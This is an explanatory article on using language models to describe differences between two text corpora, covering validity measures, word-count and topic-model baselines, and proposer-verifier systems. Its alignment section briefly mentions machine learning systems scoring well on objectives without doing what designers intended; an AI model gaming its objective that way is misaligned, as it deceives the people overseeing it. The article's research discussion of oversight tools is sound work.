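# Describing differences between text distributions in natural language with language models

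## What it means to describe a difference between two bodies of text

Describing differences between text distributions is the natural language processing task of finding phrases in ordinary language that are true more often of the texts in one collection than of those in another. Each collection is a sample from a source, which statisticians call a distribution. People have always done this task by reading, which is slow. Since 2022, researchers have built systems in which one language model suggests descriptions based on some of the texts and a second model checks each suggestion against many more.

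For example, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, used such a system to compare customers' reviews of Air Canada with reviews of its low-price subsidiary. The system returned the phrase "mentions lack of legroom" as more often true of the subsidiary's reviews. Crowd workers then judged a sample of fewer than 200 reviews that the system had not seen. In their judgment, the phrase fitted the subsidiary's reviews more often by 16 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

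### Predicates, corpus pairs and validity

The two collections, corpus A and corpus B, form a *corpus pair*. The phrase describing their difference is a *predicate*, something true or false of a single text. Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a predicate about mentioning family, which is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school", although neither sentence contains the word "family". A predicate concerns what a text means, so a person or model has to read the text to decide whether it holds.

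The *validity* of a predicate, V, is the share of texts in A that satisfy it minus the share in B:

V = (share true in A) − (share true in B)

If A is the subsidiary's reviews and B is the parent airline's, and 40% of A and 24% of B mention lack of legroom, then V = 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The percentages are illustrative, but 0.16 is the figure in the actual study. V runs from −1 to 1. At zero, the predicate does not separate the corpora, and a negative value means it describes B better than A.

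V is only the difference between two shares, so it doesn't show how large they are. Shares of 16% and 0% give a V of 0.16, and so do shares of 100% and 84%, though an airline would surely react differently to a complaint that only one group of passengers makes than to one that nearly everybody makes. V is also low for anything rare, however telling it is. If 2% of one airline's reviews described an emergency landing and none of the other's did, V would be 0.02.

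A predicate is not always clearly true or false of a real text. The 2023 definition therefore uses a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and V becomes the difference between the average certainty in A and in B. The researchers estimated the certainty for each text by averaging the answers of three crowd workers. V depends on who gives the answers, and for the legroom predicate it was 0.16 with crowd workers and 0.38 with a language model standing in for them on a different half of the reviews.

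Zhong and colleagues designed the task so that the system gets only half of each corpus, and they compute V on the held-out half. Among dozens of candidate descriptions, a few will fit the first half by luck, and testing on the second half shows which ones.

A description can be highly valid and still useless. Suppose corpus A consists of student essays with high marks, corpus B consists of essays with low marks, and the user wants to know how the writing style differs. "Achieves higher scores" has a very high V because the essays were sorted by score, but it doesn't describe their style. The 2023 version of the task therefore adds a third input, a *goal* in which the user states what kind of difference they want, and a description must be relevant to that goal as well as valid.

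### Guessing which text came from where

An earlier measure is defined differently but is nearly equivalent. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) scored a description by its *classification accuracy*. Given one random text from A and one from B, without labels, we guess that the text that fits the description better came from A. The accuracy is the probability that this guess is right. People judge which text fits better, in practice by a majority vote of crowd workers.

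This makes the task a form of statistical learning, where one searches a space of possible classifiers for the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Because every classifier here is an English phrase, a search program cannot improve it by small numerical steps, as it can a set of weights, and every measurement of its accuracy requires a person to read text. These two difficulties shape all the systems that follow.

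For a yes/no predicate, the two texts will often tie, because both satisfy it or neither does. With a tie the description gives no help and the guess is a coin flip, worth half a point. Write p for the share of A that satisfies the predicate and q for the share of B. Four things can happen:

| Text from A | Text from B | Chance | With p = 0.40, q = 0.24 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satisfies it | does not | p(1 − q) | 0.304 | 1 |
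| does not | satisfies it | (1 − p)q | 0.144 | 0 |
| satisfies it | satisfies it | pq | 0.096 | ½ |
| does not | does not | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.456 | ½ |

Adding up the points gives

accuracy = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2 = ½ + V/2

The products of p and q cancel, leaving only the difference. In the legroom example, the sum is 0.304 + 0.048 + 0.228 = 0.58, which is ½ + 0.16/2. So the two measures always rank yes/no predicates in the same order, and either can be calculated from the other.

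Read literally, the 2022 definition gives credit only when people consider the text from A to fit *more*, so a tie earns nothing and the legroom predicate would score 0.304. The half point for ties comes from the formula that Zhong and colleagues used in practice. They gave a model each pair of texts twice, with the positions swapped the second time, subtracted the second answer from the first, and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. When the two answers are the same, the result is one half.

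"Reviews of the subsidiary mention lack of legroom more often" is true of the two corpora, but it sounds more general than an accuracy of 0.58 supports. It predicts which corpus a single review came from only slightly better than chance. For comparison, the 2022 system's descriptions of clusters of Wikipedia sentences reached an average accuracy of 0.80, and descriptions by one of the researchers, who had read 20 samples from each cluster, reached 0.77. If ties count as half, these accuracies would correspond to V values of 0.60 and 0.54.

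### Comparative descriptions and paired texts

A reader can judge "mentions lack of legroom" from one review, but needs a second text for comparison to judge "is longer in sentence length", an example from the 2022 paper. Such comparative descriptions fit the 2022 definition, which always applies a description to two texts together, but not the 2023 definition, which applies it to one text at a time.

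Comparatives are good at describing differences of degree. If sentences average 22 words in A and 20 in B, "is longer" will probably detect this difference, whereas a predicate about single texts would need an arbitrary cut-off, such as "has more than 20 words". But accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap. If every text in A were just one word longer than the longest text in B, "is longer" would score a perfect 1. Comparatives also take many more judgments to check in full. With 1,000 texts on each side, a predicate about single texts needs 2,000 judgments, while a comparative has a million possible pairs, so one has to sample. The 2022 system drew 400 random pairs for each description.

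Some differences fit neither form. "Is more varied" describes a corpus as a whole, so it cannot be verified from a single text or pair of texts. If half the texts in A are very short and half are very long, while all the texts in B are of medium length, "is longer" scores exactly one half, even though the two corpora clearly differ.

The texts in A and B may also come in pairs. When two language models answer the same list of prompts, for example, each answer in A has a partner in B that responds to the same prompt. The airline reviews are unpaired, because no review in A corresponds to a particular review in B.

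For yes/no predicates, pairing doesn't change V but makes the estimate more precise. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 prompts, and 40 of the first model's answers contain a bulleted list, against 24 of the second's. V is 0.16 however the answers are paired. Suppose also that the first model used a list on every prompt where the second did. Then there are 16 prompts on which only the first model used a list and none on which only the second did, a consistency that the two percentages don't show. The standard error of V, its typical sampling error, is about 0.065 if the answers are treated as two unrelated samples and about 0.037 if they are paired by prompt.

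The result for a comparative description can depend on whether texts are paired by prompt or at random. Suppose one model's answer is always ten words longer than the other's to the same prompt, but answer lengths vary by hundreds of words across prompts. The description "is longer" has an accuracy of 1 when answers are paired by prompt. The accuracy falls to barely above one half when they are paired at random, because a long answer to a hard question is often compared with a short answer to an easy one, whichever model wrote them.

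### Proposing, checking, and what people use it for

Nearly all the systems work in two steps. A *proposer*, usually a large language model, reads a few texts from each corpus and writes candidate descriptions. A *verifier* then tests every candidate on a larger sample, so that the system can rank the candidates and drop those that fail. The work was divided this way because GPT-3, the OpenAI model used as the proposer in 2022, could take in very little text at once. Zhong and colleagues therefore showed it only five samples from each corpus at a time, ran it repeatedly on different samples to collect 60 candidates, and kept the five that did best in verification. Verification is needed because a proposer that sees only ten texts will often describe a pattern that appears in those ten by chance.

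The method is general because many questions can be posed as a comparison between two corpora, A and B. To describe *dataset shift*, the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, researchers make each set of data a corpus. To label a cluster of texts, they compare it with all the other clusters. To learn what activates a neuron, a single unit inside a neural network, they put the inputs that activate it in A and other inputs in B, and the answer might be "is military-related". To compare two models, they use each model's outputs as a corpus. Preference data records which of two answers was rated better by a person or a judge (a language model that rates in a person's place), so the chosen answers can form one corpus and the rejected answers the other.

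Demand for describing differences between bodies of text may come mostly from outside machine learning. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues gathered 675 such problems from published research and public datasets. Of these, 278 were from the social sciences, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health. The problems included comparing lies with honest statements in games of Diplomacy, and Drake's lyrics with Kanye West's.

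### Why alignment researchers took an interest

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of both papers, connected the work on text differences to alignment in a blog post, *early 2022 paper round up* (2022). One basic problem, he wrote, is that machine learning systems often find ways to score well on their objective without doing what the designers wanted. Another is that human supervision does not necessarily fix this, because people cannot easily foresee what an intervention in a complex system will do. Steinhardt suggested that the work could help with supervision, since a system that takes in and explains more data than a person could read might let people make better decisions than they could alone.

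A commenter under the post argued that one of the central challenges in alignment is that models learn things from large amounts of data that people do not know. The commenter saw describing differences between corpora as a small version of this challenge that already shows up clearly in weak systems. Their long-run interest was in classifiers that behave safely on data nobody has labels for, and they drew a parallel with *imitative generalisation*. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim of that proposal as getting a model to give the answers a human would give after learning from all the data the model has learnt from. A plain-language description could convey what the model has learnt, since a person can read it and apply it to new cases.

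The commenter also suggested that a service that trains classifiers for customers could return, with each one, a description in words and a figure for how much of the classifier's performance people would reproduce by following the description. If a company trained a classifier to sort job applications and got back "mentions a well-known university", with a figure of 90%, it would know at once that something had gone wrong. The commenter expected such a tool to catch many bugs, and thought the figure might often be close to 100% for systems mostly below human level.

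The commenter also doubted that descriptions in language could cover all, or even most, of what models learn, but thought they might close much of the gap between models and the people overseeing them. Steinhardt replied that he pretty much agreed with everything in the comment (*All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*). Zhong and colleagues had already conceded much of this doubt in the 2022 paper, where they wrote that a single short sentence is sometimes not enough for two corpora that differ in many ways, and that people know more than they can put into words.

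The commenter also objected to the word "summarizing" in Steinhardt's account of the work, because the system finds a description that helps to tell the two sources apart, and that description may leave out most of the ways in which they differ. Zhong and colleagues later built artificial corpus pairs in which, for example, every text in A was in English and every text in B was in French, while most of A was about sport and most of B was about art. By the definitions, "is in English" has the highest possible validity and accuracy on such a pair, 1 for each, but a reader given only that description would not learn that the corpora also differ in topic.

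## Word counts and topic models, and what they leave unsaid

Before language models, researchers compared bodies of text mostly by counting words. This produces a ranked list of words, which can point to many differences at once without describing any of them in a sentence. Researchers still use word counts. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), for instance, lists the words whose frequency in scientific papers has risen or fallen most over time.

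### Ranking words

Ranking words sensibly is harder than counting them. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin’ Words* with US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. They first ranked words by the gap between the two parties' rates of use, which put common words at the top. "To" dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one, because a word that makes up several per cent of all speech can show a large gap by chance alone. Many analysts delete such words, known as stop words, beforehand. Monroe and colleagues objected that this would also delete "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate about abortion.

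Ratios can give too much weight to rare words. The *odds* of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. The *log-odds ratio* is the logarithm of its odds in A divided by its odds in B. Zero means equal use, and swapping the corpora only changes the sign. In the Senate speeches, the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat. The figure for "April" was higher, at 7.4, though the word is less informative. A word that only one party used has an infinite log-odds ratio, which put "bankruptcy" among the most Democratic words in the debate.

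Both rankings ignore sampling error. The remedy in *Fightin’ Words* is to add some imaginary uses of each word to both corpora, called a *prior*, and then to divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error. If a word occurs a times among the n_A words of corpus A and b times among the n_B words of corpus B, then

δ = log[(a + α) / (n_A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α) / (n_B + α₀ − b − α)]

variance of δ ≈ 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

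z = δ / √variance

Here α is the number of imaginary uses of this word, and α₀ is the total for all words. The prior is *informative* when α is proportional to how common the word is in a larger background collection. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics as that collection.

Suppose that the reviews of the low-price airline (A) and of its parent (B) contain 100,000 words each, and that "legroom" occurs 60 times in A and 30 times in B. As background, take a large collection of reviews of all kinds, in which 100,000 words contain "the" 5,000 times, "legroom" twice and "Cancún" 0.2 times on average. With a prior of 50,000 imaginary words, α is 2,500 for "the", 1 for "legroom" and 0.1 for "Cancún". For "legroom" this gives

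δ = log(61 / 149,939) − log(31 / 149,969) = 0.677

variance ≈ 1/61 + 1/31 = 0.0487

z = 0.677 / √0.0487 = 3.07

The same calculation for all three words, again with invented counts, gives:

| Word | Uses in A | Uses in B | Gap per 100,000 words | Log-odds ratio, no prior | z, no prior | z, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,200 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.04 | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| legroom | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
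| Cancún | 4 | 0 | 4 | infinite | undefined | 1.16 |

The simple gap ranks "the" first, the raw log-odds ratio ranks "Cancún" first based on four uses, and z ranks "legroom" first. The prior hardly affects "legroom" because it adds only one imaginary use to each side, but it adds 2,500 imaginary uses of "the" to each side, which brings the two rates for "the" closer together. In the Senate speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words, and forms of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced them.

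### Regression and topic models

The log-odds ratio scores one word at a time, while regression on word features fits weights for all the words together. Each text becomes a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, usually a count or a TF-IDF weight (a count scaled down for words that occur in many documents). Logistic regression then learns a weight for every word, uses the weighted sum to predict whether a text came from A or B, and the analyst reads off the words with the largest weights. If "legroom" and "cramped" tend to occur in the same reviews, they share the weight. A penalty on large weights can set most of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list. Monroe and colleagues thought classifiers of this kind predict in the wrong direction, since a senator's party is already known and the party influences the words. That matters less if we only want to know whether two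 corpora differ in wording, which accuracy on held-out texts usefully summarizes in a single number.

A topic model groups words before anyone compares the corpora. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known topic model, a topic is a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and every document is a mixture of topics. If a review is 70% seating and 30% food, each of its words comes from the seating topic with probability 0.7 and from the food topic with probability 0.3. The fitting procedure uses only the words and searches for topics and mixtures that make them probable, so words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topic. To compare two corpora, an analyst can choose a number of topics, fit one model to both corpora, and subtract each topic's average share in B from its average share in A, much as one computes V for a predicate. The topics have no names,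 and people usually judge them by their five or ten most probable words.

### What counting does well

All these methods use every word of every text, whereas the 2022 proposer worked from ten texts at a time. *Evaluating Negative Sampling Approaches for Neural Topic Models* (2025) still lists having to sample documents as a weakness of topic methods that prompt a language model. Counting also costs almost nothing and doesn't require sending sensitive documents to an outside company. The log-odds calculation gives the same answer every time, as does regression with fixed settings. LDA usually starts from random values, so it gives identical results only if the analyst fixes those too.

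The error rate of the log-odds method is also known, at least under its assumptions. topica's *Distinguishing words*, a guide to a software package that includes the method, treats a z beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant at the 95% level. When there is no real difference, this gives a false alarm for about one word in 20, or about 500 in a vocabulary of 10,000. A careful analyst would therefore raise the cut-off to about 4.6, and "legroom" at 3.07 would no longer pass. The calculation also treats every use of a word as a separate event, although one passenger may write "legroom" ten times. Counting the reviews that contain the word avoids this problem and also turns the word into a predicate, "contains the word 'legroom'", with a V that a computer can calculate exactly for the texts at hand.

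A method for finding differences should also report none when there are none. Monroe and colleagues tested this with a second version of their model, whose prior shrinks most differences to exactly zero. They ran it on speeches about sports, in which senators mostly congratulate a team from their home state. The model found only a handful of partisan words, all with very small differences. "Football" leaned Republican, and "great" and "women" leaned Democratic.

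### What the reader has to supply

Monroe and colleagues wrote that "words tell us what they mean". This is nearly true of their own lists, since anyone who follows American politics can see from "baby" and "woman" how each party framed abortion. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) took nearly the opposite view in *What is different between these datasets?*, giving individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as an example of features that people cannot interpret.

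Whether a list of words can adequately describe a difference depends on the difference. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues compared their system's descriptions with the top five words from Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. Sometimes the words were enough. "Yo" pointed to rap, and "rank", "higher" and "university" hinted at changes in college rankings. But the style of biblical scripture lies mainly in its sentence structure, which a list of five words can't convey.

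Naive Bayes failed completely when the goal was to find the difference in topic between an English corpus and a German one. It returned words such as "the" and "die", the German for "the", because they best separate the two languages. Its reliance on individual words only partly explains the failure, since a language model with no stated goal might make the same mistake. But unlike Naive Bayes, a language model can follow an instruction to ignore the language. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other, though they compared selected examples and did not count how often each approach succeeded.

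*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people can recognise a theme in the topics that topic models produce. The study fitted LDA and two related models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight people then saw the five most probable words of a topic mixed with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and tried to find the intruder. "Apple" is easy to find in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people have to guess if they can't recognise a theme in the topic.

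People often did have to guess, or were confidently wrong. One LDA topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its words, and seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. More surprisingly, models that predicted unseen text better tended to have topics that made less sense to people, and finer-grained topics seemed less useful to them. Still, people on average found the intruder well over half the time, compared with one time in six by chance, and Chang and colleagues took their results as support for using topics to explore collections.

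Even a coherent topic needs a name, and that name is a guess. *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (2025) used LDA to compare the answers of three versions of ChatGPT. It interpreted one GPT-3.5 topic, which began "heart cholesterol disease data analysis", as being about applications of statistics in particular fields. Another reader might have concluded that a few of the exam questions were about cholesterol.

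Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, compared word lists with sentences as descriptions of text clusters. They took the first messages of 2,048 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted these messages into clusters, each defined by a predicate that a language model had written, and then split the larger clusters again. They also applied LDA repeatedly in the same way. One of the LDA topics was "ar prompt description detailed". The researchers could not tell what this meant until they read the messages, which asked for help writing prompts for an image generator. Their own method labelled this use "requesting graphic design prompts".

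The phrase is easier to understand but a little inaccurate, since "graphic design" is not quite the same as generating images. The word "ar" may be a more exact clue, because users of the image generator Midjourney type "--ar" to set the shape of a picture, but only a reader who knows this can use it. This is also a single example picked by the inventors of the new method, so it doesn't show how often LDA topics are this obscure.

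In a second example, Zhong, Wang and colleagues told the language model to group a collection of mathematics problems by the skills needed to solve them. It produced predicates that matched all five of the collection's labelled subject areas, including "requires geometric reasoning", although most geometry problems contain neither "geometric" nor "reasoning". The older method grouped the problems by similarity and then used regression to find typical words for each group. One group got "asy, draw, axis, operatorname, tabular", which are mostly commands for drawing diagrams and laying out formulas. Those words may well distinguish the group's problems from the rest, but a reader can't learn from them what mathematics the problems involve.

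Even when a word's meaning is obvious, the reason it is more common in one group of texts may not be. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party. The parks are not a partisan issue, but some states have far more public land than others. A sentence such as "discusses national parks" would be just as misleading as the words themselves.

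### Old and new methods on the same data

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing words with predicates. Butler and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on two kinds of features: TF-IDF word weights, and the answers to ten yes/no questions that a language model wrote and then answered for every text. In a further version, the model revised its questions over 15 rounds in response to the classifier's mistakes.

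| Task | Word features | Ten questions, first draft | Ten questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Emotions in online comments | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Average | 57.9% | 60.9% | 63.8% |

The questions were more accurate than word features on every task, but the gap on news topics is too small to mean much. Each test used only 100 texts, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about four points. Word features also need many examples because the classifier must learn a separate weight for each word, and here it had only 400 training texts. The advantage on emotions is more convincing, since people can express anger in many ways that share no vocabulary. The revised questions took about 5,000 calls to a language model, which is a lot of computation for a point or two of accuracy in sorting news by topic,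 though ten questions are much easier to read than thousands of word weights. Word features also beat a language model that classified the credit records directly, which scored 50.7%, about the same as random guessing.

With more training data, word features can still beat neural networks at classification. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), TF-IDF with logistic regression classified 89.9% of 1,008 items correctly, against 84.2% for a fine-tuned neural model with 421 million parameters. In *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library records, a word-frequency baseline came first at identifying register and third at identifying subject. In *Baszta* (2026), on a safety filter for Polish, word regression came close to a fine-tuned language model, scoring 0.868 against 0.911, because the task is "largely lexical". Counting words therefore finds differences in vocabulary, but finding a difference is not the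 same as describing it. The winning features in *Sirius-Tiamat* included fragments of two to five characters, which nobody could read as an explanation.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues tested their predicates on five document collections with known categories. The predicates grouped documents better than a topic model and about as well as k-means, an old clustering algorithm, run on a neural network's numerical representations of the texts. They measured agreement with the known categories using the F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. The predicates averaged 0.64, the topic model 0.43 and k-means 0.65. Unlike k-means, the predicates also gave each cluster a readable label.

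Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, which tested two other systems that use language models, TopicGPT and LLooM. LDA agreed better with the reference categories than either system on all three measures, both for summaries of US congressional bills and for invented science-fiction stories. For the stories, TopicGPT produced one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics, while LDA used 65 topics.

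Li and colleagues also tested what people learned by asking 120 people questions that required combining information from many documents. People answered first without help and then with the topics from one of four tools: LDA, TopicGPT, LLooM, or a system in which users and a language model wrote the topics together. Their answers were generally better with a tool. The choice of tool made a significant difference to how closely answers matched the reference answers on the stories, but not on the bills. Other people then compared the answers in pairs. On the bills, they preferred answers from all three language-model tools to those from LDA, but on the stories they did not prefer TopicGPT's to LDA's. The joint system did best on both the bills and the stories.

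Some users found LDA's word lists confusing at first, and one complained of repetitive or uninterpretable topics. Others liked being free to name the topics themselves. A drawback of TopicGPT's full-sentence descriptions was that 13% of the people who used it on the bills just copied them into their answers.

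## How a language model proposes candidate descriptions

A proposer writes the description itself, unlike a word count. But its prompt usually contains only a small part of the texts, so its candidates depend heavily on which texts are included.

### The 2022 prompt

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with five texts from corpus A, labelled group 1, and five from corpus B, labelled group 0. Each prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and GPT-3's completion became a candidate description. The prompt had to fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens.

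Without further controls, a typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The verifier would have to check these two claims together, and the second describes group 0 as a whole, whereas the verifier judges individual texts. The researchers therefore blocked tokens such as "group" and ended the completion at the first comma or full stop, which here leaves "is more positive". This cutoff is crude and would also shorten "is polite, formal and long" to "is polite", but it gives the verifier a single short claim to check.

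Choosing the ten texts at random works badly when the corpora overlap. In the airline example, 40% of the subsidiary's reviews and 24% of the parent's complain about a lack of legroom. In random samples of five reviews from each airline, the subsidiary would have more legroom complaints only 59% of the time. The counts would be equal 23% of the time, and the parent would have more 18% of the time.

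Zhong and colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, to predict which corpus a text came from, and ranked the texts by how confident its predictions were. They then drew ten random sets of texts from each of three pools: the top 5% of texts, the top 20% and the full corpora. Each set went into one prompt, and GPT-3 completed each prompt twice, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

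A contrast is easier to notice in the texts that the classifier classifies most confidently, but the classifier relies on whatever separates the corpora best. If A is in English and B in French, its confidence will reflect the language, and the top 5% may show a difference in topic no more clearly than other texts. A description can also fit the top 5% but few other texts, which is one reason to draw the texts for some prompts from the full corpora.

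A verifier is necessary because even well-chosen samples contain chance patterns. If a predicate is true of 30% of the texts in both corpora, V is zero, but in about 15% of random prompts the predicate will be true of at least two more of A's five texts than of B's. Texts have many such properties, so almost any prompt will show some differences that don't exist in the corpora. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-3 also sometimes wrote a description unrelated to the corpora, repeated one from its training data, or produced what the researchers called a "rant" about a single text.

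### Working backwards to get training data

Nobody had trained GPT-3 to describe differences between corpora, and no dataset of corpus pairs with correct descriptions existed. Zhong and colleagues built one by starting with the descriptions and then producing texts to match. They wrote ten descriptions, repeatedly prompted GPT-3 to extend a list of five drawn from the collection, and added the new ones until they had 302. These ranged from "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence" to "supports universal healthcare".

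GPT-3 then wrote texts meant to satisfy each description. For "loves school", the obvious text is "I love school", which would teach a model little more than to match words. The researchers therefore listed forbidden words for each description by hand, which led GPT-3 to write texts such as "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot."

For texts that did not satisfy a description, they mostly reused texts written for other descriptions. This works for a description about microwaves, because a text written for another description is unlikely to mention them. But such a text may well use the past tense, so for descriptions like "uses past tense" they wrote an opposite, such as "uses future tense", and used the texts written for the opposite instead. The opposites brought the list to 352 descriptions, and GPT-3 wrote 15 texts for each.

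Some of these texts did not turn out as intended, so three crowd workers judged each one and the majority decided. If fewer than five texts passed, the researchers wrote more themselves. Each of the original 302 descriptions then had at least five texts that satisfied it and five that did not, the same layout as the 2022 prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce each description from ten of these texts. On 54 test tasks, fine-tuning roughly doubled how often a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced a description close to a human-written one. A proposer that could only repeat the 302 training descriptions did much worse.

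In each training example, all five texts on one side satisfy the description and none on the other side do. Real corpora are less uniform. For example, 60% of the subsidiary's reviews don't mention legroom. Choosing texts that the classifier can easily tell apart makes real prompts more like the training examples.

### Adding the user's goal

For the 2023 system, D5, Zhong and colleagues used a later GPT-3 model that accepted 4,096 tokens and was trained to follow instructions. The prompt could therefore ask for a list of candidates instead of giving the model an unfinished sentence to complete. They cut each text at 256 tokens, started with 25 texts, and removed some until the prompt was under 3,200 tokens. If the texts were long, only about a dozen would fit.

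The main addition to the prompt was the goal, which described the original dataset, how the two corpora were made, who was asking, and what kind of difference that person wanted to understand. The 2022 system had none of this information, so it could only look for whatever differed most visibly. A verifier can't make up for that, because it only filters the candidates the proposer wrote. On artificial corpus pairs with a planted difference, adding the goal raised accuracy from 15% to 27% when GPT-4 was the proposer.

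The researchers also selected texts so that no single word appeared much more often on one side than on the other. This discouraged the proposer from suggesting differences that word counts could find more easily, such as "uses the word 'hey' more often".

The 2023 verifier judged one text at a time, so comparatives had to be removed from the candidates. When a part-of-speech tagger found one, GPT-3 rewrote the candidate, for example changing "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" to "includes slang or colloquial terms".

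This step missed some candidates. In a comparison of American Airlines reviews with Delta reviews, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, this is true only of American Airlines reviews, so it could have a high V even if Delta's passengers complained about rude staff just as often. The useful predicate leaves out the airline's name, but the software looks for comparatives, and this candidate has none.

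Zhong and colleagues wrote the prompt by hand and did not have the budget to test how much its wording mattered.

### Training on the best proposals

The researchers considered collecting descriptions from people to train a better proposer, and tried this on clusters of Wikipedia text. They wrote two to four valid descriptions for each pair of text groups, while GPT-3 wrote four to six, though about a third of GPT-3's were variations on others. In about a third of cases, a person found something that GPT-3 did not, but in nearly every case GPT-3 found something that people had missed. Because GPT-3 was already close to their own level, the researchers doubted that human examples would help and dropped the plan.

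Researchers have also tried self-training, which relies on descriptions being easier to check than to propose. The model writes several candidates for the same prompt, scores each one, and trains on the prompt paired with the highest-scoring candidate. Over many prompts, it should learn to write descriptions on its first attempt that are as good as those it previously found only after several.

The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-3, so they fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open model, on much smaller problems. Each problem had four texts from one cluster and four from another. In their simplified example, one group is "dog, cat, pig, cow", the other is "phone, laptop, desk, cup", and a good answer is "mentions an animal". Flan-T5 wrote eight candidates for each of 30,000 such problems, estimated V for each candidate on the texts in the prompt, and was then trained on the best of the eight. The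 test problems came from corpora not used in training.

The average V of a candidate rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own estimate, but crowd workers' judgments showed a small, though statistically significant, rise from 0.07 to 0.10 (p = 0.02). Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from how the model scored its own candidates. This is a risk when the same model proposes and scores, because training rewards high-scoring candidates even when the scores are wrong. Zhong and colleagues expected better verifiers to narrow the gap. Their scheme also ignored relevance to a goal, so it could teach a model to write descriptions that are valid but useless.

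### Proposing from mistakes

The 2022 and 2023 systems chose texts regardless of what the model had already proposed, so dozens of prompts could return the same obvious difference. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, which instead gives the model texts that its current descriptions get wrong.

HypoGeniC's descriptions are rules for predicting a label. One rule was that hotel reviews mentioning special occasions, such as weddings, are more likely to be truthful. If truthful reviews are corpus A and invented ones are corpus B, the predicate "mentions a special occasion" should be true more often of A.

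The model first writes some descriptions from a small number of labelled texts. The system then goes through the training texts one at a time. The model predicts each text's label separately from each of the top-scoring descriptions, and the system updates their scores. If enough of these descriptions lead to a wrong prediction, the system adds the text to a store of mistakes. Once the store holds ten texts, the model writes new descriptions based on them. The system then empties the store and keeps only the highest-scoring descriptions, old or new. Zhou and colleagues tried keeping 3 and keeping 20, and 20 worked better.

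Ranking descriptions by accuracy alone would be unfair to new ones, which might start with a few unlucky texts. HypoGeniC therefore borrows a formula from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts:

score = accuracy so far + α√(log t / n)

Here t is the number of training texts processed so far, n is the number on which the system has tested this description, and α sets the size of the bonus for descriptions with few tests. If α is 0.5 and t is 100, a description that was right on 45 of 64 texts scores about 0.70 + 0.13 = 0.83, and a newer one that was right on 5 of 9 scores about 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92. The newer one ranks higher for now, but its bonus will shrink as the system tests it on more texts.

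Zhou and colleagues tested the method with three language models, using 200 training texts and 300 test texts for each task. Updating the initial descriptions raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on spotting invented hotel reviews, 8.1 on predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, and 7 on predicting which of two tweets got more retweets.

But these comparisons also changed how the model used the descriptions. The version without updates used only its best description, while the full method could use several. When HypoGeniC also used only its best description, its average on the hotel reviews was 62.0%, against 62.2% without updates. It was still about four points better on headlines and tweets, but most of this advantage came from GPT-3.5, whose initial descriptions had done worse than guessing. So it isn't clear that learning from mistakes produced better individual descriptions.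 It may have produced a more varied set, which would still be useful because most corpora differ in more than one way.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, compared several ways of proposing on seven real prediction tasks. The test texts came from a different distribution than the training texts. Averaged over four language models, the results were:

| What the model works from | Accuracy |
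|---|---|
| Task description only | 62.9% |
| Sample texts in one prompt | 67.6% |
| Sample texts, then its mistakes | 67.5% |
| HypoGeniC | 72.8% |
| HypoGeniC plus research papers | 76.1% |

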